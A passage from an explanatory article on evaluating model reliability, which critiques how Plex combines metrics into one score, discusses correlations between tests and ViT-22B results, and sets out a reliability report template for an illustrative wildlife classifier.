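| HELM | Language, later also multimodal | Calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency | Volunteer maintenance, no new leaderboard results |
| VHELM | Vision-language | Win rate against GPT-4V | Built on HELM |
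| AI Agent Reliability Tracker | Agents | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | Covers models released up to May 2026 |

Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards no longer receive new evaluations. Some tests may stop working as model providers change their interfaces or withdraw models. HELM's design and code remain useful, but anyone choosing between newer models will have to run the tests themselves.

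### Plex's reliability score

Tran and colleagues combined 139 vision metrics into one score and 54 language metrics into another. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 100, with higher values better, and took the plain average. Accuracy and AUROC only needed multiplying by 100, and ECE became 100 − ECE. For log loss, they treated the loss of a uniform guess over all K classes, ln K, as the maximum, which gives

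score = 100 × (1 − loss / ln K).

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ln K is 6.91. A fall in log loss from 0.8 to 0.6, a large improvement for an ImageNet model, raises the rescaled score by only 2.9 points, from 88.4 to 91.3. With two classes, ln K is 0.693, and the same fall in log loss raises the score by ten times as much. On the Indian retinal scans, Plex's log loss was 0.45 and the unmodified model's was 0.49. This difference of 0.04 raises Plex's rescaled score by 5.8 points.

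Log loss also has no upper limit. The retina results include a log loss of 0.92 for the dropout ensemble and 1.07 for the best single model trained from scratch. Band and colleagues reduced the five grades of disease to two classes, sight-threatening or not, so both losses exceed the maximum of 0.693 that the formula assumes, and the resulting scores are −33 and −54. These were comparison systems, so they may not have affected Plex's published averages, but anyone who reuses the formula needs a rule for negative scores. Raising them to 0 would hide the difference between the two systems, while keeping them would let one dataset pull down the whole average.

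A score of 0 doesn't mean the same thing for each metric either. A program that called every US retinal scan healthy would get about 81 points for accuracy, because only 19.2% of those test scans show sight-threatening disease. A useless confidence score gets 50 points for AUROC. The three classifiers from the first section show how this affects an average:

| Classifier | Accuracy | 100 − ECE | AUROC for failures × 100 | Average |
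|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 50 | 77.0 |
| B | 90 | 100 | 85.6 | 91.9 |
| C | 90 | 100 | 50 | 80.0 |

C scores 80 even though its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling AUROC so that chance performance scores 0 would lower C's average to 63.3 and B's to 87.0, doubling the gap between them.

An unweighted average gives more weight to properties for which the team collected more metrics. Accuracy, log loss and the Brier score usually improve together, so including all three counts good predictions several times. The few-shot tests used nine datasets and four numbers of examples. If each accuracy counted separately, these tests would supply 36 of the 139 vision metrics, or 26%, while the five open-set comparisons would supply less than 4%. Averaging within each property first would give the properties equal weight. Tran and colleagues also report separate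 averages for uncertainty, robust generalization and adaptation, which reduces the problem.

### What raised the score

Larger models had higher overall scores in both vision and language. The averages showed no sign of the overfitting and overconfidence that classical theory suggests might occur in larger models. Pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet-21K also raised the large vision model's overall score, although ImageNet-21K, the smaller dataset, gave better results in the few-shot tests.

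The amount of fine-tuning data had no clear effect on scores, even though the image datasets ranged from 1,880 training examples to 1.2 million. Scores tended to be lower for satellite images, tissue slides and pet breeds, most of which are missing from JFT. Tran and colleagues suggest that similarity to the pretraining data matters more than the number of examples. This is a reasonable guess, but with so few datasets it still needs a direct test.

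The team also asked whether training loss could predict the vision scores. The table gives the correlations, where −1 would mean that the score rises in a straight line as the loss falls.

| Score | Loss on JFT (pretraining) | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.977 | −0.494 | −0.517 | −0.566 |
| Uncertainty | −0.762 | 0.173 | −0.271 | 0.038 |
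| Robust generalization | −0.973 | −0.909 | −0.965 | −0.957 |
| Adaptation | −0.982 | −0.376 | −0.360 | 0.440 |

Loss on the fine-tuning datasets tracked robust generalization well but had little relation to uncertainty. The team also compared loss on held-out pretraining data with each type of task. Most correlations were strong, with a magnitude of 0.99 for open-set AUROC. Those with calibration error and AUROC for failures were much weaker.

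The evidence doesn't show that these relationships hold for all models. If they did, a developer could save a great deal of work by using the pretraining loss to predict most of the suite and testing only the exceptions.

### What correlations between related models can show

Plex's vision models share one basic design and come in three sizes. Differences between sizes can produce a high correlation even if the loss is useless for choosing between two models of the same size. Here are six imagined models:

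| Size | Pretraining loss | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0 | 60 |
| Small | 3.1 | 62 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 70 |
| Medium | 2.1 | 72 |
| Large | 1.0 | 80 |
| Large | 1.1 | 82 |

The correlation is −0.98, as strong as the one in the Plex study. Yet at every size, the model with the higher loss has the better score, so a developer who always chose the lower loss would pick the right size but the worse model at that size.

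Correlations estimated from only a few models are uncertain. With ten unrelated models, an observed correlation of −0.762 would have a 95% interval from about −0.94 to −0.25, and one of −0.977 would have an interval from about −0.99 to −0.90. Related models provide less information than unrelated ones, so the real intervals would be wider.

A correlation between two metrics can even reverse from one family of models to another. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. Among 33 ResNets, models with better AUROC for detecting failures tended to have lower ECE (a correlation of −0.74), but among 28 XCiT models they tended to have higher ECE (0.76).

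In HELM, the relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on the science questions of OpenBookQA. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all scenarios, but the most accurate model wasn't always the most robust or the fairest.

These correlations can still save time during development. If two tests have agreed for dozens of similar models, a developer can run the faster one on every new version and the other occasionally. Before deployment, the operator should run both, because they may disagree on this model.

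The study of 523 classifiers also shows why a suite needs strong comparison models. Large Plex had an AUROC for failures of 87.7% on ImageNet. Eighteen ordinary vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better, including one with only 22 million parameters, and the best reached 88.5%. The small transformers might still make more errors overall, but the result weakens the claim that Plex's changes are needed to rank answers well.

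### A vision model with 22 billion parameters

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, ran some of the Plex tests on a much larger model, ViT-22B. They used ImageNet-C and the open-set comparison with Places365. The last row gives the average of these six metrics after Plex's rescaling.

| Measure | Unmodified, large | Plex, large | ViT-22B |
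|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet-C | 70.1% | 71.3% | 83.7% |
| Log loss, ImageNet-C | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| ECE, ImageNet-C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Collaborative AUROC, ImageNet-C | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, Places365 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| AUPRC, Places365 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rescaled average | 86.1 | 87.1 | 92.8 |

ViT-22B was better on every measure, but Plex's changes cut calibration error from 5% to 2% without a larger model. They barely affected accuracy or the detection of unknown classes. An operator whose only problem is overconfidence could therefore get most of the benefit from the much smaller Plex. The average hides this because the drop in calibration error changes it by only half a point.

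ViT-22B differs from the two large models in more than size. It divides images into patches 14 pixels wide, while they use patches 32 pixels wide, so it also works with finer detail. A fairer comparison is with ViT-e, a 3.9-billion-parameter model with the same patch size as ViT-22B. With a linear classifier on frozen features, ViT-22B's accuracy was only 0.25 points higher than ViT-e's on ImageNet (89.51% against 89.26%) but 2.8 points higher on ObjectNet. On artistic renditions, it was 0.06 points lower. An evaluator using only ImageNet would have missed that scale was still improving accuracy on one of the shifted tests.

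Fine-tuning raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but more on ImageNet, so effective robustness fell. Djolonga and colleagues also tried Plex's changes on ViT-22B and reported difficulty using them at that size. A method that helps a model with 325 million parameters needs retesting before a developer adds it to one 67 times larger.

Language models give less reason to rely on scale. In HELM, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness, ahead of many larger models. Liang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In AbstentionBench, larger versions of Llama 3.1 were hardly better at abstaining. The effect of scale therefore seems to depend on the property being measured and on how developers train the model after pretraining.

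### Averages, profiles, rankings and minimum requirements

An average makes it easy to follow progress over many models, and random errors in individual tests partly cancel. But it also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which may be unacceptable. For example, good detection of unknown species doesn't help a survey if its model fails at night. An average is easiest to justify when every result converts to the same unit, such as money lost per 1,000 photographs, because the application then determines the weights.

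A profile reports each result separately. HELM does this so that readers can see the tradeoffs. A profile suits a public benchmark, whose users have different needs, but it leaves each reader to weigh the results. Someone who already favours a model can emphasize the tests where it does well.

Tran and colleagues compared training methods by their average ranks. One advantage of ranks is that log loss doesn't have to be rescaled. But a lead of 0.1 points affects a rank as much as a lead of 20. Adding another model can also reverse the order of two existing ones. Suppose model N beats model P on three of five tests, so their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. A new model, Q, comes last on those three tests and second on the other two, between P and N. N's average rank becomes 1.8 and P's stays at 1.6, so P now leads.

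Minimum requirements are the best way to combine test results when deciding whether to deploy a model. Before testing, the operator sets a limit for each important property, and the model has to meet all of them, so a strength in one area can't hide a dangerous weakness in another. The limits can be somewhat arbitrary, since 94.9% and 95.1% are almost the same result, so the operator should be able to explain what harm each limit is meant to prevent.

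Requiring a one-sided 95% confidence bound to meet each limit makes these requirements stricter. A model that truly misses one limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing the whole suite, however many requirements there are. But a good model can fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five, so the test sets must be large enough to make failing any one test unlikely. Testing many models also raises the chance that an inadequate one passes. If 20 inadequate models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so the operator should test the chosen model again on fresh data.

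An operator can sensibly apply the minimum requirements first, then compare the remaining models by expected cost. The report should include the full profile either way, because another operator may need different limits.

### A one-page report

Pan and colleagues recommend writing down the case for a system's reliability. The template below follows that advice and adds the suite's results. The wildlife classifier and its numbers are made up.

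| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Species classifier 2.1, with 20 species, temperature 1.4 and maximum softmax probability as the confidence score |
| Use | Naming animals for an annual wildlife count |
| Failure | A wrong species enters the records without a human check |
| Conditions | Forest cameras of one make, day and night |
| Test data | 5,000 photographs from 50 familiar sites, 2,000 from 20 new sites, and 500 of 10 unlisted species |
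| Tuning | Used 3,000 other photographs from familiar sites and none from new sites |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling whole sites, whole species for the unlisted-species test, or draws of examples for the few-shot test |
| Not tested | Snow, other cameras, deliberately altered images |
| Test again when | The model, cameras, image compression or species list change |

The limits below apply to the whole interval:

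| Decision and measure | Limit | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the labels: accuracy | At least 75% | 92.0% (90.6–93.3) | 84.0% (79.5–88.0) |
| Use the labels at night: accuracy | At least 70% | 88% (85–91) | 79% (72–85) |
| Record without review: error rate among accepted labels | At most 5% | 2.5% (1.8–3.4) | **4.0% (2.6–5.9)** |
| Record without review: coverage | At least 50% | 80% (77–83) | 65% (58–72) |
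| Estimate animal numbers from the probabilities: ECE | At most 0.05 | 0.020 (0.014–0.029) | **0.070 (0.048–0.098)** |
| Same decision: log loss | None | 0.28 (0.24–0.32) | 0.61 (0.49–0.74) |
| Catch unlisted species: share sent for review | At least 75% | 86% (79–92) | Not tested |
| Add a species from 25 photographs: accuracy over ten draws | At least 70% | 79% (75–83) | Not tested |

The results in bold do not meet their limits. The survey can record confident labels automatically at familiar sites, but people should check every photograph from new ones. The error rate at new sites is 4.0%, which is below 5%, but its interval extends to 5.9%. If the observed rate stayed the same, the survey would need roughly 70 new sites instead of 20 to bring the upper end below 5%.

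The decision might be different if only cost mattered. Suppose a review costs $1 and a wrong record costs $10. Reviewing 1,000 photographs from new sites would cost $1,000. Letting the model handle the photographs it is confident about would cost $610, made up of $350 for reviewing the rest and $260 for 26 wrong records. The survey team therefore has to decide before the test whether the 5% limit is firm or can be exceeded to lower the cost.
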